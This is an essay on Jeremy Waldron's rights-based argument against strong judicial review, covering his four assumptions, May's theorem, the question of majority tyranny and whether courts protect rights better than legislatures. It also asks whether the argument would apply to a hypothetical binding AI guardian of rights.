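# The rights-based case against judicial review, and whether it also rules out AI guardians of rights

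## Strong judicial review and the society the argument assumes

Judicial review of legislation is the power of courts to decide whether a law passed by an elected legislature is consistent with a constitution or a bill of rights. American courts have claimed this power for more than two centuries, and courts in many other countries now have some version of it. Defenders value it as a protection for individuals and minorities against the majority, while critics object that a few unelected judges should not have the last word on questions that divide the public.

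Jeremy Waldron, a legal and political philosopher, gave the critics' case its most discussed modern form in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). The paper begins with a November 2003 ruling in which Massachusetts's highest court held that the state's marriage licensing laws violated the rights to due process and equal protection in the state constitution, because they implicitly limited marriage to a man and a woman. The legislature could not reverse the ruling by statute, so opponents would have had to amend the constitution. Waldron acknowledges that the decision heartened many gay men and women who felt that the old law had treated them as second-class citizens, and he says that he values many of the decisions courts have made in this way. But he objects to courts making them. Where citizens reasonably disagree about what rights people have, he argues, they should settle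 the matter through elected representatives, and a court that overrides the result denies ordinary citizens an equal say.

Governments now use AI systems to help draft and check laws, and a few legal scholars have begun to imagine AI systems in place of judges. Waldron's essay is about judges, so we can only infer whether his objection would also apply to an AI system with a court's power over statutes. The answer depends on which power he was attacking and what kind of society he assumed.

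### Strong and weak review

Strong judicial review is the power of courts to refuse to apply a statute, or to strike it down, because it violates rights. American courts mostly refuse to apply the statute. It stays on the books, but lower courts follow the precedent, so it is no longer enforced. Some European courts can remove a statute from the books. Waldron thinks the practical difference is small and aims his argument at both kinds of review.

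Under weak judicial review, courts can declare that a statute violates rights, but the statute stays in force. Britain is the standard example. *On Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2005) describes how Britain's highest court found parts of an anti-terrorism act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges could not refuse to apply the act and could only issue a declaration, which allows ministers to fast-track a change to the law. Waldron does not object to this arrangement and suggests that it may offer a democracy the best of both worlds, because courts can point out questions of rights that legislators often fail to see in a bill.

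Courts can also review a law before or after it is enacted. In the American pattern, review comes after enactment, sometimes decades later, when somebody brings a lawsuit. Elsewhere, a special constitutional court may examine a bill in the abstract during the last stages of its passage. Massachusetts has some of both. A few months after the marriage ruling, the state senate asked the same judges whether civil unions, with a ban on discrimination against the couples who entered them, would satisfy the constitution, and the judges said no. Waldron concentrates on review after enactment because some defenders of judicial review stress its roots in particular cases. He adds that a court that vets every bill before passage works rather like an unelected upper house, and that the case against giving it that power may be much the same. An AI system that scanned bills as they were introduced would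 be closer to review before passage.

Judicial supremacy is separate from the strength of review. Waldron uses the term for a situation in which courts settle important issues for the whole political system, every other official treats those settlements as absolutely binding, and the courts do not defer to the other branches' views. A court could refuse to apply a statute in one lawsuit without having supremacy in this sense. Waldron worries most about final authority, the power to settle a question in a way no other body can undo by ordinary means.

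His argument is also limited to primary legislation, the statutes that an elected legislature enacts. He accepts that courts may hold officials to the law, so an AI system that checked whether the police or a benefits office had obeyed a statute would fall outside his argument. So would the review of AI by courts, which is the subject of the essay *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though readers could take its title to mean the review of laws by AI.

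### The four assumptions

Waldron limits his argument against strong review to the core case, a society that meets four conditions. Where a condition fails, he says, the argument may not hold. The obvious worry is a legislature that shuts out or ignores a minority.

Waldron first assumes that the society has democratic institutions in reasonably good working order. Voters elect a representative legislature under universal adult suffrage, at fair and regular elections. The legislature is a large deliberative body with committees and repeated stages of debate. It also has two chambers, which Waldron thinks matters, though he knows of good exceptions in Scandinavia. Its members belong to parties and so look beyond their own districts. Citizens watch the system for unfairness, and the legislature can reform itself when they find some. Waldron's example is New Zealand, whose parliament replaced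 first-past-the-post elections with proportional representation in 1993, even though the change unsettled sitting members.

Waldron uses "working" to describe a legislature's process, not the quality of its laws. He assumes that some of the laws are just and some unjust, and that people disagree about which are which. He needs this restriction for two reasons. First, if a working legislature meant one that passes good laws, nobody would have cause to want a court to correct it, and his argument would succeed by definition. Second, citizens could not agree under that definition on whether their own society met the condition, because opponents of an abortion law would take the law itself as proof that the legislature had broken down. They can agree much more easily on whether the votes were equal and the debate open.

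He also assumes well-functioning courts that are independent, mostly unelected, and already trusted to decide lawsuits and review what officials do. These courts wait for litigants to bring them cases, hear two opposing sides and build on their own past decisions. The highest court has perhaps five or nine judges. He assumes they are capable of reviewing legislation, but this leaves open whether they should. Like everyone else in the society, they are committed to rights but disagree about them, so they too must usually decide by majority vote.

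The next assumption is a general commitment to rights. Most people in this society accept that individuals have interests and liberties which others may not deny simply because denial would suit the majority. They care about this enough to have enacted a written bill of rights. Waldron thus grants his opponents a premise they might have expected to have to defend. He writes that he is tired of hearing critics of judicial review dismissed as sceptics about rights, and he wants to argue from premises that defenders of review share. Many of them do share this one. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, defends a form of review for the same kind of healthy society.

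Lastly, the members of this society disagree about what rights there are and what they require. Waldron has in mind major questions in many modern societies, such as abortion, affirmative action, the rights of criminal suspects and limits on campaign spending. People disagree about central cases of a right as well as marginal ones. Two people who both take free speech seriously may agree that it is the key to deciding whether the state can punish racist abuse, and that this is a central case of free speech, but still disagree about the answer.

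### Disagreement, truth and the text of a bill of rights

Reasonable disagreement is disagreement that persists among people who reason in good faith and take rights seriously. To explain why it persists, Waldron draws on the philosopher John Rawls's 1993 account of the "burdens of judgment", the ordinary obstacles that keep conscientious people from agreeing. The evidence on a hard question is often complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Concepts such as liberty and harm have vague boundaries, and people's experiences partly shape how they apply them. People may therefore still disagree after free and honest discussion, without anyone being stupid or selfish.

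Rawls used the idea mainly to explain why people disagree about what makes a life good. Waldron extends it to rights and justice, where Rawls hesitated to apply it, and a reader could resist that step. Rawls thought judicial review suitable even for a well-ordered society, and one of Waldron's stated aims is to show that he was wrong. Waldron grants that some positions on rights belong to scoundrels and some to people who misunderstand what a right is. His argument requires only that most participants in most of the serious disputes are neither.

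None of this commits him to the view that there is no truth about rights. Two juries may disagree about whether the accused fired the shot, even though there is a fact about whether he did. Likewise, there may be a correct answer about whether a law violates rights, even if reasonable people disagree about what it is. Waldron adds only that the truth must not be so obvious that no one could reasonably deny it. This condition matters for AI because someone might hope that a machine will one day make the truth that obvious. Unless that happens, a believer in objective moral truth can easily accept his fourth assumption.

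A written bill of rights does not remove the difficulty. Everyone in a dispute over hate speech can agree that the free speech clause bears on it and still disagree about what the clause forbids. Waldron thinks this is because the bill's phrases were general enough for people who disagreed to enact it together, and lawyers on each side can later read their own position into those phrases. A court that strikes down a law under such a clause has therefore chosen one reasonable view over another, rather than just read out an answer that was already there.

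Early experiments with language models support the same conclusion. In a simulation published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, ChatGPT and Claude answered the questions from two American Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on affirmative action in university admissions. With no instruction about how to interpret the constitution, both systems followed the older precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action, although the Court had ruled against both. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, report that such models' answers are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments, and conclude that using them raises substantially the same theoretical issues that human interpreters face. Newer models may well answer more consistently, but that would not show that the text had settled the question,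 since a model can be consistent simply by always preferring one reading.

### Two kinds of reasons for choosing who decides

People who disagree about rights still need laws. Waldron rejects the rule that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights, because whether it violates rights is what people disagree about. Citizens need a procedure that settles the disagreement without reopening it, and reasons for the procedure that both sides can accept. Any procedure will sometimes give the wrong answer, so a citizen may have to say that a law is mistaken but was properly made.

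Outcome-related reasons favor a procedure because it is more likely to reach the right decision. They cannot assume a contested answer about which decision is right. For example, the fact that a court will probably protect abortion gives an opponent of abortion no reason to accept the court's authority. The legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh has argued more modestly from general facts about how judges and legislators work, what pressures they face, and how individuals can bring claims before each. Such facts might show that one body is better placed to find the truth about rights, whatever that truth is.

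Process-related reasons favour a procedure because of who takes part and on what terms, whatever it decides. Waldron gives the example of a parent whose child misbehaves on a bus. Another passenger may judge better whether to punish the child, but the decision still belongs to the parent. In politics, the familiar reasons of this kind are political equality and the right to vote. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that only outcomes should count in choosing a procedure for questions of rights. Waldron answers that outcomes matter a great deal, but that other things matter too. If a neighbouring state or former colonial power dictated the answer, he argues, most people would see something wrong in that even if the answer were a good one.

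He argues that outcome-related reasons support both sides without clearly favouring courts, while process-related reasons almost entirely favour the legislature. An AI system challenges the outcome-related argument more than judges did, because its makers might one day show that it reasons about rights better than either courts or legislatures.

### From drafting tools to a binding guardian

AI can have very different amounts of power in lawmaking, and drafting is at the low end. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff in the United States Congress write bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and that the lawyers who repair the drafts complain that the repairs take longer than drafting would have. In Britain, a minister told Parliament in a written answer in May 2026 that officials use AI mostly to check and critique drafts and that a lead human drafter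 remains responsible for the text (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates has gone further and wants AI to help write new laws and review existing ones, according to IE University's *AI to draft legislation?* But it has no legislature elected by universal suffrage, so it falls outside the core case however it uses AI.

At the next step up, AI gives advice on laws. Estonia's prime minister has urged his parliament to consider checking bills with AI, after a member of the public used an AI tool to find a drafting error that was costing the state about €2 million a month in gambling tax (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). The European Commission has a similar plan for finding inconsistencies in European law, according to a draft document described in *EU plans to use AI to improve laws* (Bertuzzi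 2026). These tools look for mistakes and red tape. Advisory AI vetting would be a harder task, in which an AI system publishes an opinion on a bill's effect on rights. It resembles weak review because the legislature may reject the opinion.

Advice can still carry more weight than it should. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in government agencies, warns of "values laundering", in which a system's apparent neutrality hides a moral choice. As a remedy, it proposes that AI set out the trade-offs and leave the choice to democratic institutions.

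A system's finding could also delay a bill for some months or force a second vote, much as the British House of Lords can hold up most bills but cannot block them permanently. A simple majority would still prevail if it persisted.

The binding AI guardian is at the top of the scale. It is a hypothetical AI system whose finding that a law violates rights would disable the law. It differs from a delaying system in that an ordinary majority cannot put the law back into force. A formal power to restore the law may not be enough to make a guardian non-binding. Canadian legislatures may pass certain laws notwithstanding the country's charter of rights, but when Waldron wrote they rarely did, and he counted Canada as having strong review. By the same reasoning, an AI guardian with an override that no legislature dared to use would be binding in practice.

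No country appears to have built or formally proposed such a system. Constitutional courts that use AI limit it to tasks well short of deciding cases. The Czech Constitutional Court has a chatbot that finds and summarises its case law, and every answer comes with a warning that it is not a binding interpretation (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

The closest published scheme is a thought experiment in Kieffaber's *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025). It imagines a new republic in which human legislators write the laws and a state language model, Judge.AI, replaces every judge and applies those laws with full legal force. Citizens can ask it in advance whether an act would be legal. Kieffaber uses the example against textualism, the view that judges should follow the words of a statute, arguing that consistent textualists would have to welcome the machine. But Judge.AI applies what the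 legislature enacts, so it does the ordinary work of judges without the power Waldron objects to.

Showalter (2026), in *Mere Machines*, comes closer in one respect. He argues that the American founders understood judging as the mechanical application of law, so a machine that consistently reached correct, well-reasoned decisions would be their ideal judge. He calls this a theoretical claim that rests on a hypothetical. But American federal judges refuse to apply statutes they find unconstitutional, so a machine that took over their whole office would also have the power of strong review, unless someone removed that power first.

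## Why an equal say in disputes about rights is itself a right

Waldron argues that each person has a right to take part, on equal terms, in settling what rights people have. A court with final authority denies that right to everyone outside the court, even when its decision is correct. He therefore rejects the common description of the argument over judicial review as a choice between democracy and rights, in which critics of courts want the majority to get its way and defenders want to protect individuals from the majority.

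### From having rights to deciding about them

Waldron (1993) made an early version of this case in *A Right-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights*, while campaigners in Britain were pressing for a bill of rights that courts could enforce. He started from familiar ideas, among them that people have rights which nobody may override for the welfare of society as a whole, and asked what they imply about institutions. Believing in such rights does not by itself show that a society needs a court to enforce them, because, as Waldron later put it, a clash between a court and a legislature is usually a clash between two views of rights. When judges strike down a ban on racist abuse, for example, the legislators who voted for the ban may have been trying to protect the rights of its targets.

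The positive half of the case concerns what it means to have rights. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Waldron writes that to call someone a bearer of rights is to express confidence in her moral capacities, above all her capacity to think responsibly about how her interests relate to other people's. He also takes this capacity to be the main qualification for taking part in government. So it is inconsistent for a theorist to trust ordinary people with freedom of speech and conscience and then describe the same people as selfish predators once they form a majority.

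The link between having rights and being able to reason about them is looser than Waldron makes it sound. Babies have a right not to be tortured, which protects their interests even though they can't reason about anyone else's. But this does little damage to his case, which concerns disputes among adult citizens. He needs only the claim that respecting an adult's rights includes respecting her as someone with a view about rights.

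Waldron calls the right to participate in making the laws "the right of rights". The phrase comes from William Cobbett, a radical English journalist who campaigned for parliamentary reform in the early nineteenth century. Cobbett told working people that their greatest right was "the right of having a share in the making of the laws", because they had a duty to submit to those laws.

Waldron (1998) calls participation "the right of rights", but he denies that voting matters more than any other right. He imagines a majority that votes for some limit on the free exercise of religion. If the limit stands, he thinks it is out of place to say that the right to vote has outweighed religious freedom. The voters disagreed about how far religious freedom extends, and he argues that participation is the appropriate right to exercise when reasonable people disagree about what their other rights are.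 A believer who accepts the result is therefore accepting a way to settle what religious freedom covers, without ranking voting above it.

### The argument in numbered steps

Waldron's argument has the following steps. The first five come mainly from his work of the 1990s and the rest from the 2006 essay.

1. To recognise people as bearers of rights is, in part, to trust their capacity to think responsibly about how their interests relate to those of others.
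2. The same capacity qualifies them to take part in governing their society.
3. People who have this capacity and use it in good faith still disagree about what rights there are and what they require.
4. On many of these questions the society needs a common decision, even though the disagreement will continue.
5. Each person who has this capacity, and whom the decision will bind, is entitled to an equal share in making it.
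6. Elections to a legislature, followed by majority voting among its members, give citizens roughly equal shares. A court with final authority does not.
7. Courts are not clearly better than legislatures at finding out what rights people have.
8. Therefore, in a society that meets the four assumptions, giving courts final authority over disputed rights wrongs the citizens by denying them an equal say.

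The conclusion is the equal-respect objection. Step 7 is about outcomes. Waldron says that if one institution were clearly better at identifying rights, that would weigh very heavily in its favour.

Steps 3 and 4 describe what Waldron calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. Latham-Gambi points out in *The Circumstances of Politics* that this is more than an empirical claim about how often people disagree. But these two steps alone do not lead to democracy. In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) sets out Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century argument that people who fight over justice need a decision-maker and that any decision-maker will do. A king or a supreme court would meet that need.

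Step 5 is therefore the key step, because it rules out the king. It depends on two facts about the citizen, that she can reason about rights and that the decision will bind her. Good judgment alone is not enough, since a bus passenger with excellent judgment still has no right to discipline someone else's child. Waldron expresses the claim through a citizen who asks indignantly how anyone dares to exclude her from a decision that binds her. He does not want to defend participation by its benefits, such as making people feel included, because to him this sounds like a headmaster explaining why pupils should have a school council.

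Some people who take rights seriously would reject step 5. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher of liberty, thought that people with more intelligence and education might have extra votes. Hickey (2022) notes in *Legitimacy—not Justice—and the Case for Judicial Review* that Rawls treated this idea sympathetically in 1971 without endorsing it. Rawls saw that people might accept less voting power in return for better protection of their other liberties. Many defenders of judicial review offer citizens a similar bargain. Waldron has to reply that no one may simply impose this bargain on citizens, but a citizen who would gladly accept it has less reason to feel insulted.

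### The losing citizen's two questions

Waldron's 2006 essay argues for the same conclusion by imagining a citizen who must live under a decision about rights that she thinks is wrong. The decision's supporters have tried to persuade her on the merits and failed. The question is hard, and her view is reasonable. They can still try to show her that they reached the decision fairly, and Waldron calls the theory behind this kind of answer a theory of political legitimacy.

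She can ask why this group got to decide and she did not. Even if she accepts that the group should settle the matter, she may ask why its procedure did not give more weight to the members who agreed with her.

Suppose a legislature of about five hundred members made the decision for a country of a quarter of a billion people. If a citizen asks why those members got to decide, the legislature's defenders can answer that they were chosen in fair elections, in which the citizen's vote counted as much as anyone else's. They can answer the question about weight by pointing out that the members decided by majority vote, which favours neither side in advance and gives every view the greatest weight possible while weighing all views equally.

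Someone who accepts that citizens should have equal votes may still ask why five hundred politicians should. Waldron answers that legislators should have equal votes because the people who elected them are equals. Citizens use a form of majority voting to choose their representatives, and the representatives use it to pass laws, so the whole process roughly imitates a majority vote of all the citizens. If one member's vote counted double, her constituents would have twice the influence of everyone else.

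The citizen receives only a tiny share of power, and millions of others can make the same complaint. Waldron says she gets the greatest say compatible with an equal say for each of them. He concedes that real systems fall short, through badly drawn districts or seniority rules that favour some legislators. He asks for reasonable fairness, but adds that legitimacy is partly comparative, so the citizen may still ask whether another procedure would have been fairer.

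Waldron's argument from equality may prove more than he wants. A referendum gives each voter a direct and equal share, so a comparison based only on equality would seem to favour referendums over parliaments. Waldron prefers a legislature for another reason. In the chapter on democracy, he follows John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, in thinking that a society should settle its deepest moral disputes in an assembly that represents its members in all their variety. He therefore values debate among many different representatives as well as equal votes.

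### May's theorem and a vote of five

To argue that majority voting is fair, Waldron cites a proof that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. May considered a group choosing between two options, such as passing or rejecting a bill. Each member can vote for the bill, vote against it or abstain, and a rule turns the ballots into a result. May set four conditions for this rule.

- **Decisiveness.** The rule gives a result for every possible set of ballots, and the result may be a tie.
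- **Anonymity.** If two voters trade ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality.** If every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too, and a tie remains a tie.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If the bill is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards it while nobody else changes, the bill wins.

May proved that simple majority voting is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Under this rule, a vote in favour counts as +1, a vote against as −1 and an abstention as 0. The bill passes if the sum is above zero and fails if it is below, and the vote is tied if the sum is zero.

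An example with five voters shows why the four conditions require the majority result. Ana, Ben and Chen support a ban on racist abuse, while Dina and Emil oppose it, so the ban passes under majority voting. If Chen abstains, two votes are left on each side. If those four voters then all switch sides, neutrality requires the result to reverse. But the new ballots are the same as if Ana and Ben had traded theirs with Dina and Emil, so anonymity requires the result to stay the same. The result must therefore be a tie, since only a tie stays the same when reversed. When Chen then votes for the ban, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in its favour.

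Other rules fail at least one condition. Requiring four votes out of five to pass the ban breaks neutrality because it favours the existing law. The ban loses when three people support it, and it still loses if everyone changes sides and only two people support it. Giving Ana three votes because she studied law breaks anonymity, since she and one ally can outvote the other three people.

The theorem covers only two options. With three, most voters can prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The order in which a legislature votes may then decide the winner. Majority voting also seems wrong for some choices between two options. Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher and Waldron's main opponent, persuaded him that the passengers of an overcrowded lifeboat should not vote on which person to throw overboard. Waldron thinks they may vote on a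 general rule, such as whether to draw straws or to send the oldest.

Legislatures do not follow May's rule exactly either, if the citizens are counted as the voters. Suppose nine citizens are divided into three districts of three, and a bill has two supporters in each of two districts and none in the third. If representatives vote as their districts do, the bill passes by two votes to one although five of the nine citizens oppose it. Moving voters between districts could change the result, which violates anonymity. Requiring a bill to pass a second chamber violates neutrality, because the bill then faces a harder test than the law it would replace. Yet Waldron counts two chambers among the signs of a legislature in good order.

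A defender of courts could ask why judicial review is unacceptable if other departures are allowed. Waldron's partial answer is to distinguish devices that slow lawmaking or make a settled question hard to reopen for a time, which he accepts, from taking an issue out of the vote and giving it to an unrepresentative body. The distinction is clear enough in extreme cases, but it comes from the idea of an equal say rather than from the theorem.

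### Why judges' votes need a different defence

Waldron next imagines that the citizen loses in the United States Supreme Court and asks the same two questions. The first is why these nine people should decide. The best available answer is that an elected president nominated them and an elected Senate confirmed them, often with the nominees' opinions in view. Waldron grants that this gives the justices some legitimacy. But because legitimacy is comparative, he calls this answer "staggeringly inadequate" beside the one legislators can give, which is that they must regularly face the voters and behave as though this matters.

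Waldron thinks members of the Supreme Court have noticed the difficulty. In a 1992 abortion case, Justice Antonin Scalia discussed the marches and letters aimed at the Court. If judges only studied legal texts and traditions, he wrote, the public would mostly leave them alone. But if they made value judgments, people could fairly demonstrate, because their own value judgments were as good as any taught in law schools. Scalia concluded that judges should return to text and tradition. Under Waldron's fourth assumption, that solution fails, at least for the major disputes about rights, because reasonable people disagree about what the text requires.

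The judges have more trouble answering the citizen's question about weight. When they disagree about rights, they count votes, so five justices defeat four. Their vote satisfies all of May's conditions among the nine, but so would a vote by five members of a golf club on whether a neighbour may build a fence. The theorem shows how to treat voters as equals once the group is fixed. It does not establish that those people should be the voters, or that anyone owes them equal treatment.

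Waldron thinks legislators are owed equal votes because each represents constituents who have a claim to equality. Judges vote because of the office they hold and represent no one. Giving a court's senior member two votes might be unwise, but it would not give any group of citizens less of a say than another. So the familiar defence of majority voting, that it respects people's right to be treated as equals, does not apply to votes among judges.

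Judges might have other reasons to vote this way. Majority voting may just be a convenient way to reach a decision. A defender could also appeal to the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each judge is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among nine is right about 73 percent of the time. But this argument concerns outcomes, and it favours larger groups. On the same assumptions, a majority vote among 501 legislators would almost always be right. Legislators who follow a party line are not independent, and when each member is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger group is more likely to decide wrongly, but neither point gives judges a claim to equal votes.

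Defenders of courts try to strengthen the judges' democratic credentials by arguing that the people can amend the constitution if they dislike a ruling, so leaving it unamended is a kind of consent. Waldron answers that amendments usually need more than a simple majority. The procedure is therefore not neutral in May's sense, because the judges' view stands unless a large majority rejects it. Defenders also describe lawsuits as one more way for citizens to be heard, alongside voting and lobbying. Waldron partly accepts this, but he suspects that people often go to court because they want their opinions to count for more than they would in elections. The citizen could put both her questions to a binding AI guardian as well, and it would have no voters or constituents to cite.

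### Disagreement about procedures

People disagree about procedures as well as about rights. The philosopher Thomas Christiano based an objection on this, which Waldron quotes and tries to answer. If a dispute about rights needs a procedure to settle it, then a dispute about that procedure needs a higher procedure, and so on without end. Some philosophers conclude that, since we must take a stand somewhere, we may as well take it on the rights themselves.

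Waldron replies that Christiano has not shown that the regress is harmful. A society has to choose some procedure and consider the reasons that bear on the choice. Fairness and voice are such reasons, and they arise only because people disagree. A society is not justified in ignoring them just because people disagree about them too.

Choosing a procedure by its results would not avoid disagreement about rights, because people also disagree about which results are good. In Waldron's example, a libertarian and a social democrat designing a constitution together would each want the procedure most likely to produce the laws they already favour.

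He also thinks ordinary people can handle questions about procedure. Early modern philosophers who trusted individuals to reason also trusted them to reflect on their methods of reasoning. Even Hobbes, who advised against democracy, thought the people had to choose the form of government in the first place.

A majority vote on whether majorities should decide still looks circular. Waldron distinguishes between using a procedure and favouring it. A society uses its existing system to decide whether to keep that system because it is the one it has. New Zealand, for example, held two referendums on electoral reform about a year apart, with public debate between them, and the old system lost even though the country used familiar procedures.

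The argument for settling disputes about rights by majority vote works less well when some people have no vote. Waldron finds it quite plausible that a majority of men, however large, cannot rightly decide for everyone whether women may vote. But he denies that this gives a monarch or a court the right to decide. In his view, such a society has no legitimate procedure for the question, and the best it can hope for is that one will somehow emerge.

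We know that the men's vote lacked legitimacy only because we already believe that women are entitled to an equal say, and many men once disagreed in apparent good faith. So Waldron introduces the equal say in step 5 as a moral commitment, rather than deriving it from disagreement alone, and asks people who believe in rights to recognise it as their own. I think this makes the argument less neutral but doesn't defeat it, since the core case already consists of people who believe in rights.

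### Legitimacy without majority rule

Hickey, who defends judicial review, accepts the moral commitment but doubts that it favors the legislature. Like Waldron, he thinks people will never agree on a just answer to every question of rights, and that legitimacy therefore matters more than justice when a society designs its institutions.

Hickey explains the difference between the two ideas using the philosopher A. John Simmons's comparison of the state to an insurance company. The company may be efficient, generous and useful, but that does not give it the right to force you to buy its policies. Similarly, excellent social policies alone do not give a state the right to rule. Legitimacy concerns how power comes about and whether the people under it can respect it.

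Waldron and the political theorist Richard Bellamy accuse defenders of courts of overlooking the difference and claiming, in effect, that judges know best. Hickey thinks the charge is largely unfair. He wants to defend judicial review on grounds of legitimacy itself, drawing on Rawls's later work and on the republican theory of the philosopher Philip Pettit. In 1993 Rawls held that political power is proper when the state exercises it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal, may reasonably be expected to endorse. A constitution that gives a court power over statutes might still be legitimate by a test like this.

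The losing citizen could then be told that, although she lost in court, the court is part of a constitution she could reasonably endorse. She might reply that nobody asked her. Simmons similarly objects that Rawls replaces what actual people accept with what hypothetical people ought to accept. She could also reply that a constitution without such a court is one she could reasonably endorse too, so the test does not explain why she lives under this one.

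If the test allows both constitutions, that still helps Hickey's side. A court with final authority could be legitimate even if Waldron is right that the legislature gives citizens a more equal say and that this is a reason to prefer it. The two sides would then disagree about whether every legitimate system must give citizens an equal say or whether an equal say is one good feature among others. Waldron holds the first view, and he needs it to show that judicial review wrongs citizens rather than merely serving them less well.

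### Losing a vote and losing a right

The most common worry about this view is the tyranny of the majority, since a minority's rights seem to have no security if everything depends on votes. Waldron accepts part of the worry. He says that in a democracy everything subject to good-faith disagreement is "up for grabs", including the rights that democracy itself requires. But he denies that this shows contempt for rights, because Supreme Court justices also settle disputes about rights by voting, and nobody accuses them of failing to take rights seriously. He also thinks a society can limit its government without a court to enforce the limits. Locke, for example, believed that natural rights limited what the legislature could do, yet he placed no other institution above it while the government lasted.

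Waldron then distinguishes a decisional minority, the people who lose a vote, from a topical minority, the group whose rights the vote concerns. The two may overlap a great deal, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and outvote the black legislators who oppose it. Waldron thinks people should reserve the phrase "tyranny of the majority" for cases like this.

The people outvoted on a question of rights are often not the same people whose rights are at stake. Suppose a legislature of one hundred votes on whether a religious group may use a banned drug in its ceremonies, and the exemption fails by sixty votes to forty. Eight legislators belong to the religion, and six of them voted for the exemption. The other thirty-four who voted for it lost the vote, but they didn't lose any right of their own. Even the six have suffered tyranny only if the religion really has a right to the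 exemption, and they may be sincerely mistaken about that, as any other citizen may be.

Waldron adds that when a majority violates rights, its decision is, if anything, less tyrannical than the alternatives, because at least no one was excluded from the vote. But a family that loses its freedom to worship may take little comfort in having had a vote, and may find it worse that most of its neighbours wanted the law. Waldron's point is better as a claim about procedure. If a court and a legislature made the same unjust decision, the court would have committed the further wrong of excluding people from making it.

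Some critics appeal to the rule that nobody should be a judge in his own case, and say that a majority breaks it by ruling on its own powers. Waldron replies that any body with the last word, including a court, rules on its own view. The rule makes sense when one party decides a dispute without the other, but he thinks it has no force when everyone the decision affects takes part in it.

The main worry is that the people who are outvoted (the decisional minority) will also be the people whose rights are at stake (the topical minority). Waldron expects this to be rare in the core case, because disagreement there does not usually come from self-interest. He points to abortion, where women and men are on both sides, and to affirmative action in the United States, which many white people support and many African Americans oppose.

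The examples are fair, but the explanation is weaker. Differences of experience are among the burdens of judgment. Members of a group that the police often stop and search may judge the practice differently from people whom the police never stop, and both may be sincere. Opinion would then divide by group without selfishness on either side, and the larger group would win every time. This alone is not an argument for judges, because a court drawn from the larger group might do no better. Waldron says that a society where such alignment is endemic falls outside the core case, but he does not say how often a group must lose before that is true.

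## Whether courts protect rights better than legislatures

A citizen might accept losing her say to a court if courts made far fewer mistakes about rights than legislatures do. Waldron concedes that a clearly better judge of rights would have a strong claim to decide, so he has to deny that courts make far fewer mistakes. Defenders of courts can therefore challenge that denial without disputing his argument about equality.

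### Choosing the procedure most likely to be right

Raz proposes that a society should entrust fundamental rights to whichever procedure is most likely to enforce them well, with the fewest harmful side effects, given the time and place. By this test, the legislature should protect rights where it is more reliable than the courts. If an AI system were one day more reliable than both, the test alone would give no reason to refuse it.

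Like Kavanagh, Raz thinks people can apply such a test by looking at what biases each institution, without first agreeing on a list of rights. He writes that legislators in many countries are so attached to sectarian interests that they will probably not even try to find out what rights some people have. If people tend to be biased in their own favour, it may be wise to give a decision to someone who is not affected by it.

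Raz sees that judges' distance from a dispute can count against them as well as for them. People unaffected by a decision may not try very hard to find out what is just, and someone outside a group may fail to understand its situation. Waldron adds that legislatures include representatives from different parts of society to supply this understanding. He also notes that judges have given in to prejudice themselves. The United States Supreme Court refused to protect citizens of Japanese descent from internment during the Second World War, and in 1842 it struck down a Pennsylvania law that protected African Americans from slave-catchers.

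Democracies also design their procedures to produce good decisions. They exclude children from voting to secure some maturity of judgment, and they send bills through two chambers and public hearings partly to get better laws. Waldron borrows Rawls's term "imperfect procedural justice" for such a procedure, whose results people can still criticise on their merits. A criminal trial is the usual example, because a fair trial can still convict an innocent person.

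### Three doubts about courts

Defenders of courts often say that judges see how a law affects a real person. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that this gives them moral insight that legislators lack. Waldron thinks this contact with real people is mostly a myth. He argues that by the time a dispute reaches a supreme court, the judges are debating the right in the abstract and hardly any trace of the original person remains. Advocacy groups have usually picked the plaintiff because she illustrates a general point.

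Legislators hear about individuals too, through lobbying, hearings and debates. In 1994, for example, New Jersey created a register of sex offenders after a convicted offender raped and murdered a girl, Megan Kanka. Waldron thinks a legislature is better placed than a court to judge what one such case should mean for a rule that affects millions of people. He quotes Eisgruber, who defends judicial review but admits that judges hear from only a few parties and may lack the information to assess a whole social or economic system. But Megan's case is an awkward example for Waldron, since public anger about one crime can produce a harsh law against a group that few voters want to defend.

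Waldron also doubts that a written bill of rights helps judges think clearly. He argues that judges repeat its general phrases until those phrases stand in for everything anyone might want to say about a right. Because judges worry about their authority to overrule a legislature, they spend much of their time arguing about how to interpret the text, which leaves less time for the moral question.

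Omissions from the text can matter as much. Suppose a bill of rights protects property but includes no right to welfare. Judges may then give property more weight than they would if the bill included both rights, and strike down laws the legislature passed to provide welfare.

Waldron makes this point in general terms, but the Lochner era in the United States is a good example. The era is named after a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. Using lists compiled by the historian William Forbath, Waldron counts about 170 cases between 1880 and 1935 in which state and federal courts struck down laws on labour relations and working conditions. If workers had a right to those protections, the courts violated rights by enforcing the constitution as they understood it. Fallon thinks one kind of error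 is worse than the other, but courts can clearly make both.

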